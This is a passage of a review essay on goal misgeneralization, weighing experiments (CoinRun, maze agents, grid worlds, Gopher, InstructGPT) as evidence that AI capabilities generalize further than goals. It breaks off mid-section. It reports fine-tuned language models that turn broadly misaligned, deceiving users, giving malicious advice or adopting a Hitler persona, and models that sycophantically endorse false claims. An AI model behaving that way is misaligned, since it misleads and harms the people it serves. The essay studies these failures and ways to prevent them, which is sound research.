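# Goal misgeneralization experiments as evidence that capabilities generalize further than goals

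## What is the claimed asymmetry, and what would count as evidence for it?

In AI safety, the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment is a prediction that a trained AI system, in situations unlike those of its training, will remain competent but will not stick to the goals its designers tried to instil. Since 2021, several research teams have trained systems that fail in this way, and readers have often taken the results as evidence for the prediction. One agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. How much such a case proves depends on exactly what the claim is, and people tend to state it loosely.

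### Lethalities 21 and 22

The best-known statement of the asymmetry comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone, posted to the forum LessWrong on 5 June. He gives a different argument for the asymmetry in each of two numbered points, Lethality 21 and Lethality 22.

Lethality 21 attributes the asymmetry to feedback. A question such as what the environment is like has close to a single right answer, so training pushes very different systems towards the same beliefs. In the version of *AGI Ruin* on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, reality "hits back" at a wrong belief. The belief leads to a wrong prediction, which makes the system do worse in training, and the next update corrects it. Faulty habits of reasoning are corrected in the same way. But many different goals are internally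 coherent, and if one of them scores well on every case in training, training won't correct it, however badly it would do elsewhere. Lethality 21 therefore concludes: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

In Lethality 22, Yudkowsky argues that a fairly simple core explains why complicated thinking machines work, which is why general intelligence exists and not just special-purpose tricks. A training process that finds this core also produces competence in many new domains. He sees no comparable core of alignment, and certainly none that training would find easily. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, restated the idea with a physical metaphor. He argues that systems learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully from many kinds of training, so good capabilities form an "attractor well" that systems slide into. The well doesn't determine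 a system's goals, and no second well pulls those goals towards what humans want. He calls the moment when a system slides into the capabilities well a "sharp left turn".

The evidence offered for both points is human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of an organism's genes reach later generations, including those in relatives), and it produced people who can reach the Moon but who also use contraception. Yudkowsky treats this as the only known case of an optimization process producing a general intelligence. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues had made the same comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), but warned that they did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

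Lethality 21 applies once capabilities have started to generalize *far*, while Lethality 22 applies once they have started to generalize *at all*. This small difference matters for testing because a small game-playing agent might meet only the second condition.

### How a system can learn the wrong goal from the right reward

A neural network is essentially a large set of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the method used in most of the early experiments, the network controls an agent in some environment, and a rule written by the designers assigns a numerical reward to the agent's behaviour. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward affects the agent only through these adjustments. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training stops, the agent's actions depend on what is now inside the network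 and no longer on the reward.

In one example, an agent in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and all the doors in training happen to be red. The intended goal is "reach a door", but "reach something red" earns identical rewards in every training maze. The second is a proxy goal, one that earns about as much reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior later. The training data are underspecified because they fit both goals and so can't determine which one the agent learns. That becomes clear only when the agent is put in a maze where the goals differ, such as one with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. This change is a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the situations of training and those of use, and the agent is said to be operating out of distribution.

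The reward in this example was correct, unlike in specification gaming, where the designers reward the wrong thing and the system does it. Scoring the bad behaviour with the designers' own reward function distinguishes the two. Specification gaming scores high because the flawed reward function rewards it, while the agent that runs to a red object in the new maze scores zero.

### Four ways a shift can turn out

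The agent in the new maze can keep or lose its skill at navigating, and it can keep or lose the intended goal.

| | Intended goal kept | Intended goal lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability kept** | Goes reliably to the blue door | Goes reliably to red objects that are not doors |
| **Capability lost** | Tries for the blue door, gets stuck on the way | Wanders or freezes |

Goal misgeneralization is the top right cell. Hubinger and colleagues described only the top row, and noted the danger of a system whose "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author, set out both dimensions in a short note, *2-D Robustness*, in August 2019. Researchers usually measure robustness as a single number, the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Mikulik argued that this number hides the distinction that matters most for safety, because we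 would rather some systems be totally confused in a new situation than competently pursue the wrong thing. He also admitted that neither dimension had an obvious measure.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a concrete reason to distinguish the failures. An agent may plan with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions will probably make the agent more competent in new situations. But if the scoring is systematically wrong, they also make it more effective at reaching the wrong result, so a standard remedy for poor generalization could make matters worse.

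The bottom left cell, where the goal generalizes but capabilities don't, gets much less attention, although it is the reverse of goal misgeneralization. The claim that capabilities generalize *further* than goals implies something about how often systems land in this cell. A commenter under Mikulik's note gave the example of robots that plan by search. In a new setting, such a robot still has the reward its programmers wrote down, but finding a good plan is too hard for its search algorithm. This kind of failure is difficult to observe in an ordinary trained network, because it is hard to tell where an agent stuck in a corner was trying to go.

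### Two definitions

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, who ran the first experiments, defined goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning as behaviour that earns low reward in the test environment but still looks goal-directed. To judge whether behaviour looks goal-directed, they used a framework called Agents and Devices, which compares two explanations of an observed path.

The "agent" explanation supposes that something was pursuing a goal. For each candidate goal *R*, one asks how probable the path would be if the agent pursued *R* but took a random action some fraction ε of the time. One then averages over every ε from 0 to 1 and over all the candidate goals:

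p_agt(τ) = (1/N) Σ_R ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε, where N is the number of candidate goals.

Under the "device" explanation, the system follows a lookup table that maps what is directly in front of it (an empty cell, a wall, the start or the goal) to a move. Averaging over all such tables and all values of ε in the same way gives p_dev(τ). If p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ), the behaviour counts as goal-directed.

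The team tried this on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. In the table a smaller negative log-likelihood means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent model (−log p) | Device model (−log p) | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions: shortest route to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: goal moved, shortest route to the *old* square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
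| Capability failure: random moves unless the path meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Intended behaviour: goal moved, shortest route to the new square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For goal misgeneralization, the gap between 30 and 14.1 is large. If the logarithms are natural, the agent model makes the path about eight million times as probable as the device model does. For the capability failure, both models fit the path very poorly, though the device model does slightly better, at 69 against 72. The agent test alone cannot distinguish an agent that goes to the old square from one that goes to the new square, since both score 0.9999. Low reward distinguishes them, which is why the definition needs both parts. The researchers scripted all these paths instead of taking them from trained networks, so the table shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly but gives no evidence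 about how trained agents behave. They also conceded that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, wanted a definition that would cover any learning system, and they built it in three steps:

1. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training from scratch. Rewording a prompt counts as tuning, and so does a little further training.
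2. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well, with no tuning.
3. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, yet its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other one.

They illustrate this with a simple flight-booking assistant. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night, then books the highest scorer. It learns the weights from its user Alice's past choices. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, which means she dislikes expense and night flights and hates stops. In one training example she picks a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her weights give these flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. But weights of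 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who likes expensive night flights, give scores of 9, 1 and 3, and so pick the same flight. They match her other recorded choice too. Her dislike of stops is enough to explain both choices, so the data don't determine the signs of the other two weights. Given a different set of flights, an assistant with the wrong weights books the one she would like least. Changing two weights would fix it, so by the first step it is capable of serving her.

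Both definitions are based on behaviour, and neither requires the network to represent a goal explicitly. They differ when an agent pursues the proxy competently but could not have done the intended task in the new setting. Langosco's definition counts this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues call it a capability failure because their definition requires the agent to be capable of the intended task. They also describe their account of "capability" as provisional, and it depends heavily on what counts as "quickly".

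### Four claims of rising strength

A demonstration of goal misgeneralization could support any of four claims, and each asks for more evidence than the one before.

1. *Goal misgeneralization can happen.* One clear case in a trained system is enough, and it does not matter if the researchers rigged the environment to bring it about.

2. *It is common.* This takes a rate, measured over training set-ups that nobody selected for showing the failure. Shah and colleagues concede that they deliberately designed many of their examples, which therefore reveal little about likelihood. They suggest taking the features that stay fixed throughout training, varying them at test time, and counting what fraction produce the failure.

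3. *It is commoner than the reverse.* This is the asymmetry claim turned into something countable. Researchers would have to apply the same shifts to the same systems and tally both kinds of failure, including cases where the system still aims at the right thing and can no longer do it. They would also need some way to measure competence apart from aims. One reader of Mikulik's note proposed inferring the goal behind a system's behaviour in the new setting, training a fresh system on that goal, and counting the training steps it needs to catch up.

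4. *It happens for the reasons given in Lethalities 21 and 22.* Tallies alone cannot establish this. Support for Lethality 21 would be training that weeds out wrong beliefs while leaving wrong goals alone, within one system. Support for Lethality 22 would be capable systems with different training converging on common machinery for thinking, and failing to converge on goals.

The last claim is the one MIRI's researchers care about. In *Sharp Left Turn*, a reviewer of Soares's essay complains that people in the field keep reading it as a remark about observed trends and missing the specific dynamics it describes. Soares listed in advance some results that would not reassure him. If a language model answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions, he considers that "not much evidence either way", because he expects systems to improve on such measures before the sharp left turn.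 A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might systems passing certain capability thresholds without the turn, though he could not specify the thresholds beforehand. He grants that this inconveniently leaves sceptics with little evidence until it is too late. It is also a problem for experimenters, because it is unclear what result from a small system he would count as evidence against his view.

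### The order of events

Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano were publicly discussing related worries by 2016. In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues coined the term "inner alignment" for the problem of getting a learned system's own objective to match the one it was trained on. Their paper contained no experiments. Langosco's team released the first experiments in a May 2021 preprint, using the term "objective robustness", and switched to "goal misgeneralization" in the version published in 2022. Yudkowsky's list came out in June 2022, and the paper by Shah and colleagues in October.

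The first experiments came about a year before Lethalities 21 and 22, so they cannot have been designed to test those claims. But they are not independent of the idea, since Langosco's team took its problem from Hubinger and colleagues and used the same analogy with evolution. In 2021 the team said it hoped to convince other machine-learning researchers that the problem exists, and it chose and altered its games with that aim.

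## What did the first experiments with game-playing agents find?

The altered games came from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style video games that generates levels automatically, with enough variety that an agent can't succeed by memorizing moves. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with only screen pixels as input. They rewarded the intended behavior in every game, but at test time they changed a feature that had stayed fixed throughout training, such as the position of the goal.

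### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. During training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The team then moved it to random reachable places. The agent still dodged and jumped skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds (the numbers that set a network's starting state) behaved the same way.

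Either "go right" or "go to the wall" would explain this behavior, so the team tested them separately. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, produces an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" whose estimates of future reward guide the actor's training. The team tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

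The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The actor kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there, whereas an actor that matched the critic would have stopped at the wall or turned back to it after passing through. One network had therefore learned two different proxies, with the critic valuing the wall and the actor moving right. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

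### Does the agent ignore the coin completely?

An agent that ignored coins would still run into some of them, because they often lie in its path. Langosco and colleagues treated the coin as invisible to estimate how often such an agent would miss it. Their trained agent missed the coin less often, even when every coin in training had been at the end of the level. This suggests that the agent had at least a weak tendency to seek the coin.

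Shah and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they replicated the experiment. They used another training algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results over 10 seeds, with 1,000 test episodes. Making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score, which suggests the agent collected coins only by accident.

Later work mostly agrees with these findings. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that only alternated between moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%. The script did nothing to avoid monsters, so the trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points may come simply from surviving longer. These scores are not comparable with Langosco's because the two teams used different baselines. In one level, the standard agent jumped endlessly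 against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, also trained a CoinRun agent, and their analysis suggests that its internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

The discrepancy with Langosco's baseline remains unexplained. It may only reflect differences between the trained networks, but most of the evidence suggests that the agent can barely detect the coin. This complicates the standard description of CoinRun, in which the agent keeps its capabilities and loses only the goal. If the network has no representation of a coin, the quick tuning that Shah and colleagues allow in their test of capability would have to teach it to detect one, so the network seems to lack a capability as well as have the wrong goal.

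### The maze and the keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in a maze game, where the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese. They always put the cheese in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

Keys and Chests differs slightly in that the proxy is a useful step towards the intended goal. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth fetching. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys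 were an easier target to learn because they gave the agent something to achieve more often than chests did.

### One wrong goal or several?

Langosco's team had also trained a series of maze agents, each with the cheese confined to a square region of a different size in the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), a group supervised by Alexander Turner, examined the internals of one of these networks. They chose the agent whose training region was five squares by five, and collected 5,239 mazes in which the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point.

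The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". One of these, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although only steps should matter to an agent trying to arrive quickly. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it, and that the network has several goals that depend on context.

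The researchers found traces of the cheese goal inside the network. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. Eleven of these channels track the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in these eleven with numbers from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the mouse to the corresponding spot, past the real cheese. This control was only partial, and it worked worst for spots far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team didn't find.

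This agent had learned both the intended goal and the proxy, so classifying it as having either kept or lost its goal would be inaccurate. However, Mini and colleagues found that the two agents with the smallest training regions, one and two squares wide, never went after cheese outside the top right five-by-five area, so the original description fits those agents.

### Which proxy does an agent learn?

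In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, placed at random so that the agent couldn't rely on its position. They then tested the agent with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to find lines rather than yellow things. The result looks like evidence that such networks rely more on colour than on shape.

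A later study cast doubt on that reading. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the screen to the agent's 64-by-64-pixel input erased lines about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a cleaner version with small mazes and pure colours, and trained over 1,000 agents. Most of the first 100 still chose the yellow gem over the red line, but many of those same agents chose the line when it was green.

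The researchers propose an explanation based on how computers store images. The network receives separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. If it relies on the red grid, it gets little signal from a green line and heads for the gem. When the researchers removed the background textures and offered a red line against a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent favoured green over red accounted for about 56% of the variation in how strongly it favoured the yellow gem over the red line.

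These agents differed only in their random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to find a white line, and exactly one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating very well. If a study trains only one agent, the proxy it reports may therefore be due to chance.

The newest work finds more order than that. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others had a second goal in a later stage of training. The researchers then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose from, with 100 episodes per pair. They assigned every object a score for each agent and modelled the choice between A and B as

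P(A chosen over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in the remaining quarter 89.73% of the time. Nothing in training required the agents to be this consistent.

In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow-gem result. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone, by simulating how the value of each feature grows as the agent learns. In the model's simplest form, all values start at zero. After training on a red cross, a cross of another colour has a fraction s²/(s² + c²) of the red cross's value, where s and c measure how readily the network learns from shape and colour. If s is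 twice c, crosses of other colours have four fifths of the red cross's value, and red objects of other shapes have one fifth.

The full model has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, including some that trained with distracting objects in the maze. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, even though reversing the order clearly changed some agents. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one algorithm and one seed per training history, so their results don't show how much the seed effects that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found would change the pattern.

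### How much variety prevents the failure?

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin, and more randomization improved it further. This finding has the most bearing on Lethality 21, because a small amount of contrary evidence changed what the agent pursued.

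The team also recorded how often the agents died or got stuck, but it counted those failures on the training levels and the missed coins on the altered levels. Comparing the two therefore can't show whether capabilities or goals hold up better when the levels change.

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position differently, spreading the training coins evenly over the last 20% of the level. The resulting agent handled coins placed anywhere in the level, including the first 80%, where none had appeared during training.

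The problem was harder to remove in the maze. As Langosco's team enlarged the region where the cheese could appear in training, the agents did better on fully random mazes, but they kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese's location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was by then an imperfect guide even in training.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out why a wrong goal can survive some contrary evidence. They call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there can cost the agent reward. Suppose a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, total rewards run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the ordinary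 levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so

average loss in training ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.

If α is no larger than ε, training can stop with this agent. If a fraction β of levels in deployment are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy makes the agent fall short by more than C on each, then it falls short by more than βC on average. The theorem shows only that training *can* end this way. Whether it does depends on what the network learns easily, which the theorem doesn't cover.

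They then measured the threshold in three simple grid games. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels in versions of the cheese-in-the-corner maze and Keys and Chests, but only about 1% in a third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule, and it was the smallest nonzero share that Langosco's team tried.

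### Training methods meant to prevent it

Adding variety is easy when the designers already know which feature to vary. Several teams have looked for methods that work without this knowledge.

Trinh and Nguyen let their CoinRun agent request help from a supervisor in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its performance. But when the decision to request help depended on the agent's internal state, the agent did so only after making mistakes. This fits their finding that the network doesn't register the coin, since such a network can't detect that the coin has moved.

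Armstrong and colleagues, two of them from the company Aligned AI, tried an algorithm called ACE. Their agent first explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. ACE compared the images with those from training and produced two candidate goals, which turned out to match "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". A person could then pick the right one by looking at a typical image for each. After another 100,000 steps of training on the chosen goal in the altered levels, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. A version that pursued both goals, with no human choice, got it 65.42% of the time. The subtitle of *CoinRun* claims that this solves goal misgeneralization, which is too strong because the agent still misses more than a quarter of the coins. ACE is also proprietary, so other teams can't readily check it.

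Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer a guarantee against serious goal misgeneralization, though under demanding conditions. It relies on regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets on a level and the most that any agent could get there. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax regret training, an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce that worst-case regret. An agent that goes to the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels, however rare they were at first. If training gets the worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, the agent will score within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels, including the mix it meets in deployment.

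The practical versions fall short of this ideal. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all of the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, while ordinary training failed. Some of them failed when these levels were rarer, because an adversary that mostly replays levels it has already sampled can't use one it has never sampled. The best combination succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But it calculated the highest possible reward on each level exactly, which is feasible in a small grid but not in most real tasks. When the same adversary had to estimate that reward from the agent's past scores, it did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary training. An agent rarely gets a high score when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low and led the adversary to the wrong levels.

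The guarantee also assumes that the designers can generate the distinguishing levels and that their reward remains correct on those levels. Both conditions are easy to meet in CoinRun, where the designers only have to move the coin and check whether the agent touched it.

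## Does the same failure appear in other learning systems, including language models?

In CoinRun and the mazes, the researchers caused the shift by moving an object. Shah and colleagues gathered five more examples, two of them with language models. In these, something else changes, such as the length of a run or the agent's companion.

### Two grid worlds

In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points. When a monster runs into a shielded agent, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters early on, after which shields are useless. This agent kept collecting them anyway and got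 fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem because those episodes included stretches without monsters.

The short episodes contained enough information to distinguish the two goals, since the agent sometimes scored by collecting an apple and never by collecting a shield. But preferring shields reduced its reward only slightly while monsters were around, so training put little pressure on that preference. The failure was also partial, because the agent's behaviour fell somewhere between the intended goal and "always take shields first", much as one of the maze agents pursued both the cheese and the corner.

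In Tree Gridworld, the agent learns continuously, with no separate test phase, and earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first it chops so badly that any improvement increases its reward. Then it becomes good enough to clear almost all the trees, and its reward stays near zero for a long time, until it learns to leave some standing. The agent's growing skill causes the shift here. This is a weaker example than the others because the agent had no experience of scarcity and eventually learned the intended behaviour. But when Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct, so later learning could not bring them back.

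### An agent that follows the wrong guide

The team found its next example in earlier work on "cultural transmission", in which an agent learns by watching another. The agent moves through a 3D world full of obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present and sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the route.

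The researchers then swapped in an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and did far worse than an agent moving at random (which usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1). The agent received its past rewards as input, so it could in principle have noticed the losses and started exploring. But its partner had never been wrong in training, so it had no practice distrusting a partner. The researchers never directly rewarded following, but they trained the network to predict the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn.

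The same agent can also fail by losing its capabilities. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Whether the agent lost its capabilities or only its goal therefore depended on the shift, so the choice of which shifts to test could determine which failure appears more common.

### Gopher and InstructGPT

Goal misgeneralization can occur without reinforcement learning, and even without any change to a network's weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt that instructed it to give the value of an expression once it knew all the variables. The prompt included ten sample dialogues. In each, the computer asked the user for the values of exactly two unknowns before evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns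 well, but when the user asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user responded.

Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. "Goal" is a strong word for this, since copying the format of the ten dialogues would produce the same output. Their definition allows the word because it concerns only behaviour. The example does clearly show that lack of ability wasn't the problem, since Gopher could do the sum.

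Shah and colleagues call their last case, InstructGPT, only a possible example. OpenAI had fine-tuned this model (trained it further, on a smaller set of data) to be helpful, truthful and harmless, using people's ratings of its answers. Yet it gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that the fine-tuning mostly involved innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" lead to the same response. That would make the case goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. If they would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the feedback itself was wrong, and the case is specification gaming. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings were noisy, with some raters favoring such answers and others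 opposing them.

Anyone can look up the reward for touching a coin in a video game, but when the reward comes from many people's judgements, there may be no definite fact about what reward a particular answer would have received.

### Emergent misalignment

Later work on language models often starts with a well-behaved assistant and examines what further training does to it. In emergent misalignment, an assistant fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated areas too. Owain Evans, whose team identified the effect, described it in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. After training on code with security holes, for instance, a model might deceive users, give malicious advice or praise the Nazis.

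The misalignment is broad, but it doesn't appear in every answer. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) covers three fine-tuned models, one each for medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered 168 prompts from outside its own domain, eight times per prompt. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the misalignment as uneven across questions. The original model's internal activity on a question partly predicted how well a fine-tuned model would behave on it.

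Evans's leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. An assistant that is kind and honest about everything except Python code would be a strange character, and the model's original training text contains few like it. A generally malicious character fits the bad code just as well and is more familiar. His team got a similar result without any bad examples. They fine-tuned a model on 90 innocuous biographical facts, such as a favourite soup or composer, which together matched Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers had carefully kept politics out of the data.

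Emergent misalignment isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense when the training examples themselves teach bad conduct, because then there is no correct reward to learn the wrong lesson from. But it matters for the asymmetry claim because a disposition generalized very far, from code to conversations about history. Aims and attitudes, like skills, can therefore carry over to new situations. The model's original good conduct did not last. Evans expects that narrow training in ethical behaviour could also spread if researchers applied it to a badly behaved model. In his view, the practical difference is that there are many ways to be bad, whereas developers want one quite specific kind of good behaviour, with extreme reliability.

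Low rates of misalignment after fine-tuning may come from training on unusual data of any sort, rather than from the model learning to be bad. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, reports an experiment with two harmless training sets, one about aesthetic preferences and the other about scatological ones. An automated judge still classed 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) from the first model as misaligned, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) from the second. An earlier study had found 4.01% after training on deliberately harmful code. Unusual data is a less convincing explanation for rates around 30%, though the studies used different models and criteria.

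Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from good examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a description of how a model should behave, before fine-tuning them for alignment. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. The fine-tuning left the models' values underspecified, just as training left the agents' goals underspecified in the maze experiments with coloured lines and gems. The random seed determined the outcome in those experiments, but here developers can influence it.

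### Learning a skill without the bad habit

A closer counterpart to CoinRun appears in *Selective Generalization*, a 2025 study of how to improve a model's capabilities without spoiling its behaviour. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it, a small language model, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked whether it was right. The proposed answers were always correct, so "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user proposes" fitted the data equally well.

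After training, the model was better at these problems and at finding remainders, which the data never explicitly mentioned. It had also become more sycophantic, endorsing false claims about arithmetic, capital cities and medicine, though the effect was weaker outside mathematics. The team counted an endorsement only if the model gave the correct answer when asked plainly, so ignorance can't explain the result. The CoinRun experiment lacked this check, and its agent may barely have been able to detect the coin.

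In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-8B, to give harmful medical advice while behaving well on all other subjects. They had about 300 examples of good conduct to work with. Mixing these into the training data didn't help, and even made general behaviour slightly worse. Giving the examples more weight did help, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A simple penalty worked better:

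total loss = task loss + λ × (divergence from the original model on the good-conduct examples),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It keeps the model's probabilities for different replies close to what they were before fine-tuning. Of the seven methods the team compared, this one and a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers gave the best trade-off, but neither removed it.

The "skill" in this experiment is itself bad conduct, so it isn't surprising that it competes with good conduct. The arithmetic experiment is a fairer test. Its most promising method removed the part of each training update that conflicted with examples of the assistant correcting false claims about capital cities, but the results varied a lot across six training runs. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a later approach that temporarily strengthens the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that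 the model is under less pressure to learn it. This approach achieved a better trade-off than prompting and penalty methods.

Azarbal and colleagues also ran a toy experiment that complicates the claim that goals are especially fragile. They taught Gemma an arbitrary rule for assigning colours to points based on an accompanying word, and it reached 100% accuracy. When they then reversed the colours only for words about positive emotions, accuracy for every other category of word fell to zero. A colour rule isn't a goal or a value, so some of what looks like fragile alignment may just be a network forgetting what it is no longer trained on.

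### Are the errors of stronger models coherent?

Goal misgeneralization requires a system to go wrong in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error in language models is consistent at all. They generally ran each question at least 30 times on the same model and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

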